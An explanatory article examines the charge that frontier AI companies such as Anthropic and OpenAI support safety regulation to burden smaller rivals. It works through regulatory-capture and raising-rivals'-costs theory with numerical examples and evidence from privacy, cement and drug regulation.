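# Do AI companies back safety regulation to raise their rivals' costs?

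## What are AI companies accused of when they ask to be regulated?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have repeatedly asked governments to regulate those systems. Their proposals range from published risk assessments to government authority to block a model's release. Critics say such rules would protect the companies asking for them, because a large company can pay for compliance more easily than a small one. They call this regulatory capture, a term for industry influence that shifts public policy toward private interests. The critics include startup investors, a White House adviser and researchers at competing firms, and they don't all mean the same thing by the term.

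The latest round of the argument began on 30 November 2026, when the leaders of three AI developers called for limits on their own field within hours of one another, as VandeHei and Allen recounted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the labs. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model's training or release. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable "superintelligence" may become relative to people. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, was less specific. He endorsed a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, published by the Prime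 Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The statement's core principle is that humans must always retain control over AI.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, replied that Amodei's plan was plainly regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote. A fixed cost stays the same however much a company sells. If an audit cost $2 million, a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.02% of it on the audit, and a startup with $20 million would spend 10%. Sacks added that big labs also benefit from selling a single model family, because they can spread one round of testing over all their customers, which businesses that build many small custom models cannot do. In response, VandeHei and Allen cited safety advocates' long-standing point that small models carry risks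 too, especially when users can download and alter them.

### The companies and the rules in dispute

The incumbents in this dispute are the few established developers of the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The challengers are smaller or newer developers that compete with them or are trying to. Some challengers sell their models, and others give away open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Open-weight models are often the cheapest alternative to an incumbent's paid service. Their developers cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it, so a rule that holds developers responsible for what happens after release is much harder for them to meet.

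A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model can lose that status within months. Lawmakers need something they can measure, so they usually define frontier models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. One draft bill that circulated in Congress in October 2026 set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations. Sacks objected that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His worry makes sense if the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, because more companies can then afford to cross it each year.

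Lawmakers can also use a revenue threshold, the yearly revenue above which a rule applies to a company. California's SB 53, a 2025 safety law that Anthropic supported, sets it at $500 million. The two kinds of threshold cover different firms, because a well-funded startup can train an enormous model before it has earned anything, and a company with high revenue can train a small one.

The most contested proposed rule is licensing, which would require official approval before a company trains or releases a model. Sacks has called it "a DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices known for their queues, and Fortune (2026) reported the accompanying warning that models would wait in long lines. Third-party evaluation is milder. An outside body tests a model or a company's safety practices and reports what it finds, but it need not have the power to stop a release. Amodei's November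 plan is somewhere between the two, because a developer can go ahead unless the government blocks the model, whereas under licensing it has to wait for approval. For a startup with six months of cash, that wait could matter more than the price of the test.

### How the charge developed

The accusation took shape in 2023, after Altman told a US Senate committee in May that a new agency should license the most capable models. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that some AI executives stood to profit from a government-protected cartel, shielded from startups and open-source competition. In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. The same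 month Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. These critics were discussing much weaker models than today's, and regulation that might be passed, since no American statute on frontier safety existed yet.

By October 2025, critics had actual state laws to attack. Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

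The fullest version of the charge is in *Anthropic Armageddon*, a July 2026 Washington Examiner column by Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser. Miller compared Amodei's proposals to letting makers of patented drugs design an approval process for generics that is so costly that no generic reaches the market. Miller wrote that independent testing sounds reasonable, but that only wealthy companies could afford it and a ten-person startup could not staff a complex compliance programme. Miller called such rules barriers to entry, meaning costs or requirements that keep new firms out of a market while established firms stay profitable. Much of the argument depends on what a test or a compliance programme costs, but the column gives no figure for either.

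The argument changed again in September 2026, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for pacing, a deliberate and shared slowing of frontier development. The essay acknowledged that Anthropic's advocacy had drawn accusations of regulatory capture before. Sacks now made a simpler argument, reported in Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), that a company that wants to slow down needs nobody's permission. Amodei answered in November that only a law can bind every developer. Both men can cite Anthropic's own conduct. It promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, rather than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) linked the shorter wait to pressure from investors and the race with other labs.

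Other critics that autumn wanted regulation but distrusted the companies backing it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called it foolish to say that AI needs no rules, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Former government evaluators and other experts told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). This complaint is about who writes the rules and has little to do with startups.

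### Three claims in one accusation

Someone who calls a safety rule regulatory capture may mean that it burdens challengers more than incumbents, that a company supports it because of that unequal burden, or that the resulting policy leaves the public worse off. The second claim describes a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs, which means profiting by making competitors' costs rise more than one's own. People tend to make all three claims together, but each can be true when the others are false.

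A safety rule can have an unequal effect on large and small companies even when no incumbent sought an advantage. Suppose a legislature orders the $2 million audit for any model that might help someone design a pathogen, over the objections of every large lab. As a share of revenue, the audit would cost the startup 500 times as much as the giant. The public would still be better off if the audit prevented one serious attack.

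Suppose a large lab lobbies for licensing because its executives expect the paperwork to put a smaller rival out of business. Legislators pass the rule but exempt companies below a revenue threshold, including the rival. The lab's motive was as cynical as critics allege, but it has to pay for compliance while its rival doesn't, and the public may well benefit from the checks.

Regulation can also harm the public without any scheme and without putting challengers at a disadvantage. If all the labs sincerely supported a three-month delay before each frontier release, and the extra testing never found anything, hospitals and businesses would have waited for nothing, and the delay would have cost the incumbents most. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), explained that a lab earns back much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up and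 margins shrink, so every week of delay cuts into that window. Ball was describing the largest developers. A startup waiting for approval of its only product could fare even worse, so who is hurt most depends on which models the delay covers.

In much of the public dispute, people are answering different claims, some about the companies' motives and some about the effects of the rules they support. Sacks's 2025 accusation was about motive, as the word "strategy" implies. In a March 2026 podcast quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), he allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology but still called its policies capture, because they help big companies and create "moats" that new entrants cannot cross. Miller also set Amodei's motives aside before listing the effects. Alexander disputed the claim about motive in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He pointed out that AI researchers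 without company ties are just as worried, and that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That is a serious reply to Sacks's 2025 accusation, but it doesn't address his 2026 one, because a sincere person can still write a rule that ruins small firms.

Anthropic's defence, in a post that The Code archived, is that it tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, for instance by asking for more rigorous tests of frontier models than of less advanced models. Whether the rules have that effect depends on thresholds and prices, whatever the company intends. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern is genuine but objected that an industry should not police itself and that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

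Harm to the public is the least argued of the three, although it should matter most to a legislator. To show it, critics would have to weigh the accidents and attacks that a rule prevents against the competition it suppresses. Miller predicted that the next breakthroughs will probably come from small developers. If that is true, losing competition would do serious harm, but the prediction doesn't show how much the rules would improve safety.

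### Capture by weaker rules

Scholars use "capture" to mean more than rules that are too heavy for rivals. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define it as an industry intentionally turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. That includes rules that are too strict for newcomers and rules that are too lenient on the industry, which they call "corrosive" capture. An industry can also win over the officials who enforce a law without changing the law itself. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, describes this kind of capture and cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years.

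In AI policy, the usual way to weaken regulation is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A company could benefit from supporting a modest federal safety law if that law displaced stricter state ones. Critics raised this possibility about Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026, apparently the same text that Sacks attacked for its compute threshold. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer who favours strong AI regulation, judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Critics therefore faulted the draft both for covering too many startups and for being too lenient on the big labs. Both complaints could be right, since they concern different clauses. A month later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further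 in most areas. Mowshowitz endorsed that position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

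## How can a company gain from a rule that costs it money?

A company that pays $2 million for an audit required by a safety law comes out ahead only if the law brings it more than $2 million in extra profit, through higher prices or through customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival. Sacks's remark that big labs can absorb fixed costs explains how they would survive such a law, but not why they would want one. Economists have worked out when a company gains from a rule that costs it money, and it happens less often than people suggest in the public debate about AI.

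### Regulation as something an industry acquires

The main claim of George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Governments can compel people and companies cannot, and Stigler argued that industries try to obtain this power for their own use. Economists had long treated regulation as a cure for market failures such as pollution or monopoly, in which private trade serves the public badly.

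Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter its market. A cash subsidy is less attractive, because new companies enter the market to share it. For example, the American quota on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been just as good for the industry, except that refiners would have had to share it with anyone who built a new refinery.

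An industry can also ask for rules against a substitute, as American railways did when trucks began to take their freight. By the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The railways influenced weight limits, but so did farmers and the condition of the highways. Stigler compared the limits across the states and found that they were stricter where the railways' average haul was short, which is where trucks competed best, and looser where there were many farm trucks and good roads.

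Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses little. Someone who pays a few extra dollars a year for petrol has much less reason to study import quotas than a refiner does. Companies, however, can free-ride on each other's lobbying, since each benefits from a favourable law whether or not it helped pay for the campaign. Stigler conjectured that industries with a few large firms can put more money into lobbying.

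The article's evidence was weaker than its claim. When Stigler tested whether large and urban occupations got licensing laws earlier, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. A reassessment that ProMarket published fifty years later puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. People now associate the article with "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

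Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, corrected the idea that one group wins everything. In this model a politician tries to get the largest possible majority, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

In one model of regulation, a bigger transfer to an industry makes the people who benefit more likely to support the politician and the people who pay for it more likely to oppose the politician. The politician stops increasing the transfer when one more dollar would lose as much support as it gained, which happens before the industry has earned all it could. A regulated price therefore normally ends up below the price a monopolist would charge. Some producers may even lose from a rule that helps most of the others.

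If Peltzman is right, a lab that asks for a safety law will rarely get the one it asked for. Legislators also hear from startups, from businesses that buy AI and from voters who fear it, and they can win support by adding requirements the lab dislikes or easing the rules for its smaller competitors. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Peltzman's later, less absolute version of Stigler's thesis, in which a rule can do good on balance for health or safety and still favour established firms. An example is the requirement that drug companies bear the cost of proving that a new drug works.

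### A rule that costs the rival more

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a company can gain from a measure that also raises its own costs. It starts with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until a smaller one gives up. The large company loses money first and may never earn it back. If it can raise the smaller company's costs instead, the smaller company cuts its output straight away, and the large one can charge more or sell more even if its competitor stays in business. Ways to raise a competitor's costs include supplier boycotts, industry-wide wage contracts that hurt labour-intensive companies, and government regulation.

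In one model, a dominant company competes with a group of small ones. When the small companies' costs rise, they offer less at any given price, which leaves more customers for the dominant company. The dominant company is sure to gain if the price at which it can sell its existing output rises by more than its average cost does. The gain is larger when buyers have few alternatives, and it disappears if they would all leave at the slightest price rise.

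Suppose only two companies, an incumbent and a rival, sell the same AI service. The price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total amount they sell, and each unit costs either company 10 to supply. Each company sells the amount that earns it the most profit, given what the other sells. If the rival sells q₂, the incumbent does best by selling (90 − q₂)/2, and the same formula applies to the rival. When each sells 30, neither can earn more by changing its amount. The price is then 40, so each company makes a profit of 30 on each of its 30 units, or 900 in total.

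Now a law requires a safety check on every unit. The check adds 2 to the incumbent's unit cost and 10 to the rival's, perhaps because the incumbent has automated it. The incumbent's sales rise to 32, the rival's fall to 24 and the price goes up to 44. The incumbent earns 32 on each of 32 units, or 1,024, and the rival earns 24 on each of 24 units, or 576. The incumbent's profit is 124 higher than before the law, even after it spends 64 on safety checks.

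Not every rule that hurts the rival more has this effect. If the unit costs are c₁ for the incumbent and c₂ for the rival, the incumbent sells

q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3

and its profit is q₁ squared, because its margin on each unit equals the number of units it sells. Suppose the law raises c₁ by a and c₂ by b. Then q₁ changes by (b − 2a)/3, so the incumbent gains only if b is more than twice a. The price rises by (a + b)/3, which is more than a under exactly the same condition, so the result agrees with Salop and Scheffman's test. Other combinations give these results, rounded:

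| Rise in incumbent's unit cost | Rise in rival's unit cost | Price | Incumbent's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.0 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 2 | 41.3 | 860 | 860 |
| 5 | 10 | 45.0 | 900 | 625 |
| 2 | 10 | 44.0 | 1,024 | 576 |
| 0 | 10 | 43.3 | 1,111 | 544 |
| 2 | 0 | 40.7 | 822 | 940 |
| 10 | 2 | 44.0 | 576 | 1,024 |

If the incumbent's cost rises by 5 and the challenger's by 10, the incumbent only breaks even. So critics who show that a rule burdens challengers more than incumbents have not yet shown that incumbents profit from it. The factor of two applies when there is only one challenger. With ten challengers all facing the higher cost, the incumbent would break even if their costs rose 1.1 times as much as its own.

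A rule that costs every company the same usually hurts them all, as it does in this example when both companies' costs rise by 2. But Salop and Scheffman found that if something already keeps newcomers out and buyers hardly react to price, an equal cost rise can increase the price by more than it increases average cost, so the whole industry profits. This requires a demand curve with a different shape from the straight line used here.

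Buyers also lose when the price rises from 40 to 44. Their surplus, the gap between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 1,800 to 1,568. The incumbent gains 124, the rival loses 324 and buyers lose 232, so together they are 432 worse off. Salop and Scheffman remarked that courts often face no difficult trade-off in such cases, because higher costs generally mean higher prices. A safety law does involve a trade-off, because its checks can also prevent harm. If they prevent more than 432 worth of harm, the public gains, even though the incumbent has profited at its rival's expense.

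### A cost that keeps a newcomer out

Sacks was complaining about fixed costs, which work differently. Suppose the law makes each of the two companies pay 100 for a yearly audit, however much it sells. Supplying one more unit still costs 10, so neither company changes its sales and the price stays at 40. Each earns 800 instead of 900. An incumbent can profit from a fixed cost only if the cost drives a competitor out or stops one from entering.

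Suppose the incumbent starts alone. It sells 45 units at a price of 55 and earns a profit of 2,025. A newcomer can enter by spending 700 to train a model, money it cannot get back if the venture fails. If it enters, each company will earn 900 from sales. That would leave the newcomer 200 ahead, so it enters, and the incumbent's profit drops from 2,025 to 900.

The incumbent gains from the law only if compliance costs between 200 and 1,125. A cost above 200 would wipe out the newcomer's gain, so it would stay away. At 250, the incumbent keeps the market to itself and earns 2,025 − 250 = 1,775, nearly twice the 900 it would have earned with a competitor and no law. Below 200, the newcomer enters anyway and the law only adds to the incumbent's expenses. A cost of 150, for instance, leaves the incumbent with 900 − 150 = 750. Above 1,125, the incumbent has no competitor but earns less than the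 900 it would have earned without the law.

To use a law in this way, an incumbent would have to know its challengers' finances well. If the newcomer could train its model for 500 rather than 700, it would make a profit of 400 before compliance costs, so a compliance cost of 250 would not keep it out. The incumbent would have lobbied for a law that cut its own profit to 650. The calculation also assumes that both companies pay the same compliance cost. If the newcomer were exempt, it could still enter profitably.

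The harm to buyers is harder to see than the harm from the safety check. Buyers pay 55 when they could have paid 40, but they also paid 55 before the law, so nobody can point to a price rise. The company kept out of the market does not complain either. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to government rules, argues that legislators hear too little from entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market, because these entrepreneurs are not organised.

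*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a version of this threshold for AI. An incumbent decides how open to make its model, and a second developer decides whether to pay a fixed cost to enter. If that cost is small, the incumbent cannot keep the second developer out by being less open, but it may still do so by charging low prices. If the cost is large, entry is unprofitable even when the incumbent is fully open. Customers at least get a low price when the incumbent has to charge one to deter entry, but they get no such benefit when a compliance cost deters it instead.

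### A law that requires what one company already does

An incumbent gains most easily from a rule that costs it nothing, such as a law requiring everyone to adopt its existing practice. The economist Bruce Yandle gave an example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In the thirteenth century, London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in the realm to have the same dimensions as London cloth, so only weavers elsewhere had to change. Salop and Scheffman argued that modern product standards can likewise exclude competitors at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

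In the two-company market, a rule that adds 10 to the rival's unit cost and nothing to the incumbent's raises the incumbent's profit from 900 to 1,111. When the rule adds nothing to the incumbent's cost (a = 0), any added cost to the rival meets the condition that b must be more than twice a.

A company can gain in this way even if complying costs both companies the same. Suppose the incumbent chooses to run a safety check that costs 2 per unit, while its rival runs none. The incumbent earns 822 and the rival 940. If a law then makes the rival run the same check at the same cost, each earns 860. The incumbent gains 38 because it was already paying for the check, so the law raises only its rival's costs. A company that adopted the check out of conscience and wants competitors held to the same standard has the same financial interest in the law as one that adopted it as part of a plan against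 its rival.

AI bills that require developers to publish safety plans or test for dangerous capabilities could benefit any lab that already does so, by adding more to its rivals' costs than to its own. How much the lab gains depends on the wording. A legislature can name the result it wants and let each company find the cheapest method, or it can prescribe a method that one company already uses. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) argues that firms with an established technology, especially a patented one, prefer the prescribed method. For example, the 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern states welcomed the requirement because clean western coal lost much of its advantage.

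### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants a law because it would hurt competitors can hardly give that as its reason. Yandle explained how such laws pass anyway, with a story about American rules that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the rules on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close. Without needing to like each other or even meet, the two groups both helped the rules pass: the Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers shared some of their profits with the politicians.

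Yandle came to the theory through his work at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, which reviewed proposed federal regulations. When he joined in 1976, he expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove expensive rules, but some were afraid that he would succeed.

Bootleggers and Baptists want different details in a law, so outsiders can look for signs of each group's influence. Yandle pointed out that bootleggers would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want to stop other people's sales and keep their own customers. He treated some clauses as clues that both groups were at work, such as stricter limits for new plants than for old ones. The equivalent in AI would be a law that required approval for new models but not for those already on the market.

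The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the large labs as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that people inside the industry may share their fears, but argues that the resulting rules will still fall hardest on small firms. The two roles are harder to separate in AI than in Yandle's story. Amodei, for example, worried about superintelligence before Anthropic existed, and the company might now profit from regulation. Someone with both a sincere concern and a financial interest is hard to place in Yandle's scheme.

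The theory also predicts the alliance whether or not the Baptists are right. Nearly every popular law makes money for someone, so a critic who looks for a bootlegger afterwards will usually find one. Yandle wrote that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere".

### How well the theory fits frontier AI

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture because the subject is technically complex, the stakes are high and a few large firms hold most of the power. Complexity matters because officials who cannot judge a model have to rely on the companies that built it. R Street adds that companies could use this advantage to shape legal definitions so that the costs fall on others. High stakes matter because few politicians want to oppose something called a safety rule, particularly when 62 to 79% of people favour regulating AI, according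 to surveys Metcalf cites.

These conditions could equally produce rules that are too weak. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts, who were mainly worried that companies would use their influence to get weak rules, lopsided ones or none at all. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up. A lab that officials depend on for expertise can use that position against challengers or to get an easier law for everyone, including itself.

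Frontier AI also has several incumbents, which weakens the case that they back regulation to exclude rivals more than critics usually acknowledge. In the market described above, a single incumbent would give up as much as 1,125 to keep one newcomer out. With two incumbents, each would give up at most 394, with three 182, and with five 60. The amount falls because competition among the incumbents has already lowered the price, and the newcomer takes sales from all of them. According to research cited by the R Street Institute, the lead at the frontier has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. A rule that shut out all ten would be worth more, about 193 to each of five incumbents before their own compliance costs.

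The incumbents would also have to agree on who pays for the lobbying. Suppose three of them would each gain 132 from a law, and the campaign to pass it costs 200. Together they would gain 396, but none would pay for the campaign alone. If Anthropic lobbied for licensing purely to keep startups out, OpenAI and Google, its closest competitors, would share the benefit for free. Three or four companies can reach an agreement far more easily than thousands of farmers can, so this objection is not decisive. But the free-rider problem makes another incumbent a more likely target than a ten-person startup. A lab with an expensive safety programme may care most about a large competitor that spends less on safety.

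R Street draws the opposite conclusion from the same competition. It reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and argues that this pressure gives companies a stronger reason to seek protection. They may well want it more, but each would get a smaller share of the benefit. Politicians would also gain less from providing it. Peltzman reasoned that regulating prices and entry wins the most support in industries that are either fully competitive or monopolised. Where a few firms compete, the price is already between the competitive and monopoly levels, so changing it pleases fewer people.

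A rule may not apply to some rivals. If a safety law adds 2 to the incumbent's unit cost and nothing to the rival's, the incumbent's profit falls from 900 to 822 and the rival's rises to 940. That rival could be a developer in another country or anyone running an open-weight model they have already downloaded. Stigler thought it impossible to regulate only one part of a connected market, and doubted that bus companies could gain much from regulation when their passengers could share cars. Similarly, if AI customers can switch to an open-weight model whenever the incumbents raise their prices, the incumbents cannot raise them very far.

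The accusation therefore depends heavily on which models a law covers. An audit law that doesn't cover foreign and open-weight models would do little to exclude challengers, although it might help an incumbent win customers such as banks and hospitals if they insist on a model that has passed the official tests. An incumbent would gain much more from a law that also restricted open weights or banned foreign models. Governments can have similar motives. Yandle accused the European Union of using the Kyoto climate protocol to raise American costs, and Lancieri's *AI regulation* examines how both countries and companies use AI rules to protect their interests.

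Many of the rules under discussion apply only to frontier models, so they may cost the leading companies more than their followers. If a rule adds 10 to the leader's unit cost and 2 to a follower's, the leader earns 576 and the follower 1,024. Delay also hurts leaders more, because a three-month review would use up much of the short earning period that Ball described while followers kept working. A company that cared only about profit would support such a rule only if it expected the rule to hurt followers more than itself.

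A company may also back a rule without expecting any advantage over its rivals. The R Street Institute mentions firms that support regulation because they expect something harsher if they stay out of the debate. If the likely alternative is a licence that costs each lab 300, an audit law that costs 50 leaves every lab 250 better off. Companies can also gain together in other ways. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general AI model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. Some safety requirements left both companies better off and made the product safer. Badly designed minimum standards made the product less safe, because the developer cut back on its own safety work and relied on what the law required of the second company.

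## What happened to competition when other industries were regulated?

Economists have found widely varying effects of regulation on competition in several industries. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, the market for website technology became more concentrated within a week, but most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year. After the United States tightened drug approval in 1962, the number of firms introducing new drugs fell by more than half within a decade.

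### Privacy law on the web

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies may use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Most websites share visitors' data with outside vendors that sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, so the GDPR made every vendor a legal risk to the site. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the vendors of more than 27,000 websites during 2018, using software that appeared to each site as a visitor in France.

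One week after the law took effect, the average site had dropped about two of its 14.5 vendors. Sites mostly kept the big ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all market shares and runs from nearly 0, for many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose from 146 to 171. It fell slightly among vendors other than Google and Facebook, so those two companies account for the whole increase.

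Large vendors gained here because websites chose them. Concentration rose about as much on sites that showed visitors a privacy notice as on sites that didn't, which suggests that visitors' greater trust in famous names did not cause the increase. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites preferred large vendors because they offered a better product or seemed legally safer.

By the end of 2018 the overall index had fallen back to 146, although advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated than before. The fall is hard to interpret because European regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have concluded they could ignore the law. Strict enforcement might have made the rise in concentration last. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that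 concentration rose.

The effect on mobile apps was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, but those apps had only about 3.3% of total usage. The 47.2% fall in the number of new apps probably did more harm.

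The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. This suggests that developers could not predict which apps would succeed, so higher costs discouraged successes as well as failures. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from the app market by 32%, or by about 13% if apps are much closer substitutes than they assumed. The 32% estimate also leaves out the value of better privacy. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to location or contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that decline had begun earlier.

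The study had no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of apps from each of six countries outside the EU. The law applies to any developer with European users, which could explain the losses elsewhere, but so could a worldwide change in the app business. The timing makes the GDPR the more likely cause. Exits jumped from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 just as it took effect, and new apps became scarcer in Apple's store too. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already built.

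### Entry costs in the cement industry

Cement is a closer comparison for frontier AI than apps are. Cement makers have to build a plant before they can sell anything, whereas app developers can start with very little money. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) studied how the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act affected cement makers. Regulators usually estimate the cost of such a law by asking engineers what existing plants will spend to comply. Ryan also examined how the law changed companies' decisions to enter, expand or leave the industry.

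Nobody can directly observe what it costs a company to enter a market, so Ryan recorded how cement companies behaved in different market conditions and worked out what their costs must have been for that behaviour to be profitable. By these estimates, the amendments significantly raised the sunk cost of entry, the money a newcomer cannot recover if it fails. The resulting loss to the cement market was between $810 million and $3.2 billion.

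The usual engineering estimate would have missed the harm to consumers. Ryan found that it also gets the effect on established companies backwards, because it counts their compliance costs but not what they gain when fewer competitors enter. This is a real example of the entry deterrence described in the theory. But Ryan's estimates cover only the cement market, so they leave out the benefits of cleaner air, which could be worth more than $3.2 billion.

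### Drug approval after 1962

Some proposals for an AI regulator are modeled on drug approval or aviation safety. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that a new drug is safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress also required them to prove that a new drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already kept thalidomide off the US market under the older law.

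Peltzman published the best-known evaluation of the 1962 drug amendments in 1973. Companies had introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman concluded that the amendments had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the proportion of ineffective ones. He estimated that weaker competition cost consumers $50 million a year in higher prices. The larger loss, $300–400 million a year, came from illness and deaths that the missing drugs could have prevented.

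The FDA and other critics objected that Peltzman had not separated the law's effect from other causes. Researchers might have run out of easy discoveries after the productive 1950s. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon (1977) responded by citing their comparison of the United States with Britain, where companies faced the same scientific difficulties but less regulation. The research cost of each new drug rose in both countries, but more in the United States, where they estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled it.

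Grabowski and Vernon also counted who was still producing new drugs:

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs introduced | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest firms' share of new-drug sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

There were only a third as many new drugs, so fewer firms would have had one even if the law had treated them all alike. The drop in new drugs cannot explain why the four largest firms doubled their share of new-drug sales, although with 76 drugs a few best-sellers can change the shares a lot. These firms' share of all drug sales hardly changed, so anyone looking only at the overall market in 1971 would have concluded that the law had no effect on concentration.

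The large firms were mostly multinationals, and they could test and sell a drug abroad while the FDA was still reviewing it. Between 1960 and 1962, 38 of the 57 American-discovered drugs that reached Britain had been on sale in the United States first. Between 1972 and 1974, only 8 of 28 had.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, again used Britain as a control to estimate the effect on firms of different sizes. Small American drug companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest lost only a little, and they apparently gained overall because weaker competition increased their sales more than enough to offset this. Few studies of any industry come closer to showing that a safety rule made incumbents richer, but this does not imply that the incumbents arranged it.

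### An advantage without capture

Stigler advised economists to infer a law's purpose from its effects: if large firms gained, they had probably got the law passed. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, argued that this inference is unreliable. He built a mathematical model of a drug regulator that favours no company and found that the regulator still approves the products of larger, older companies faster.

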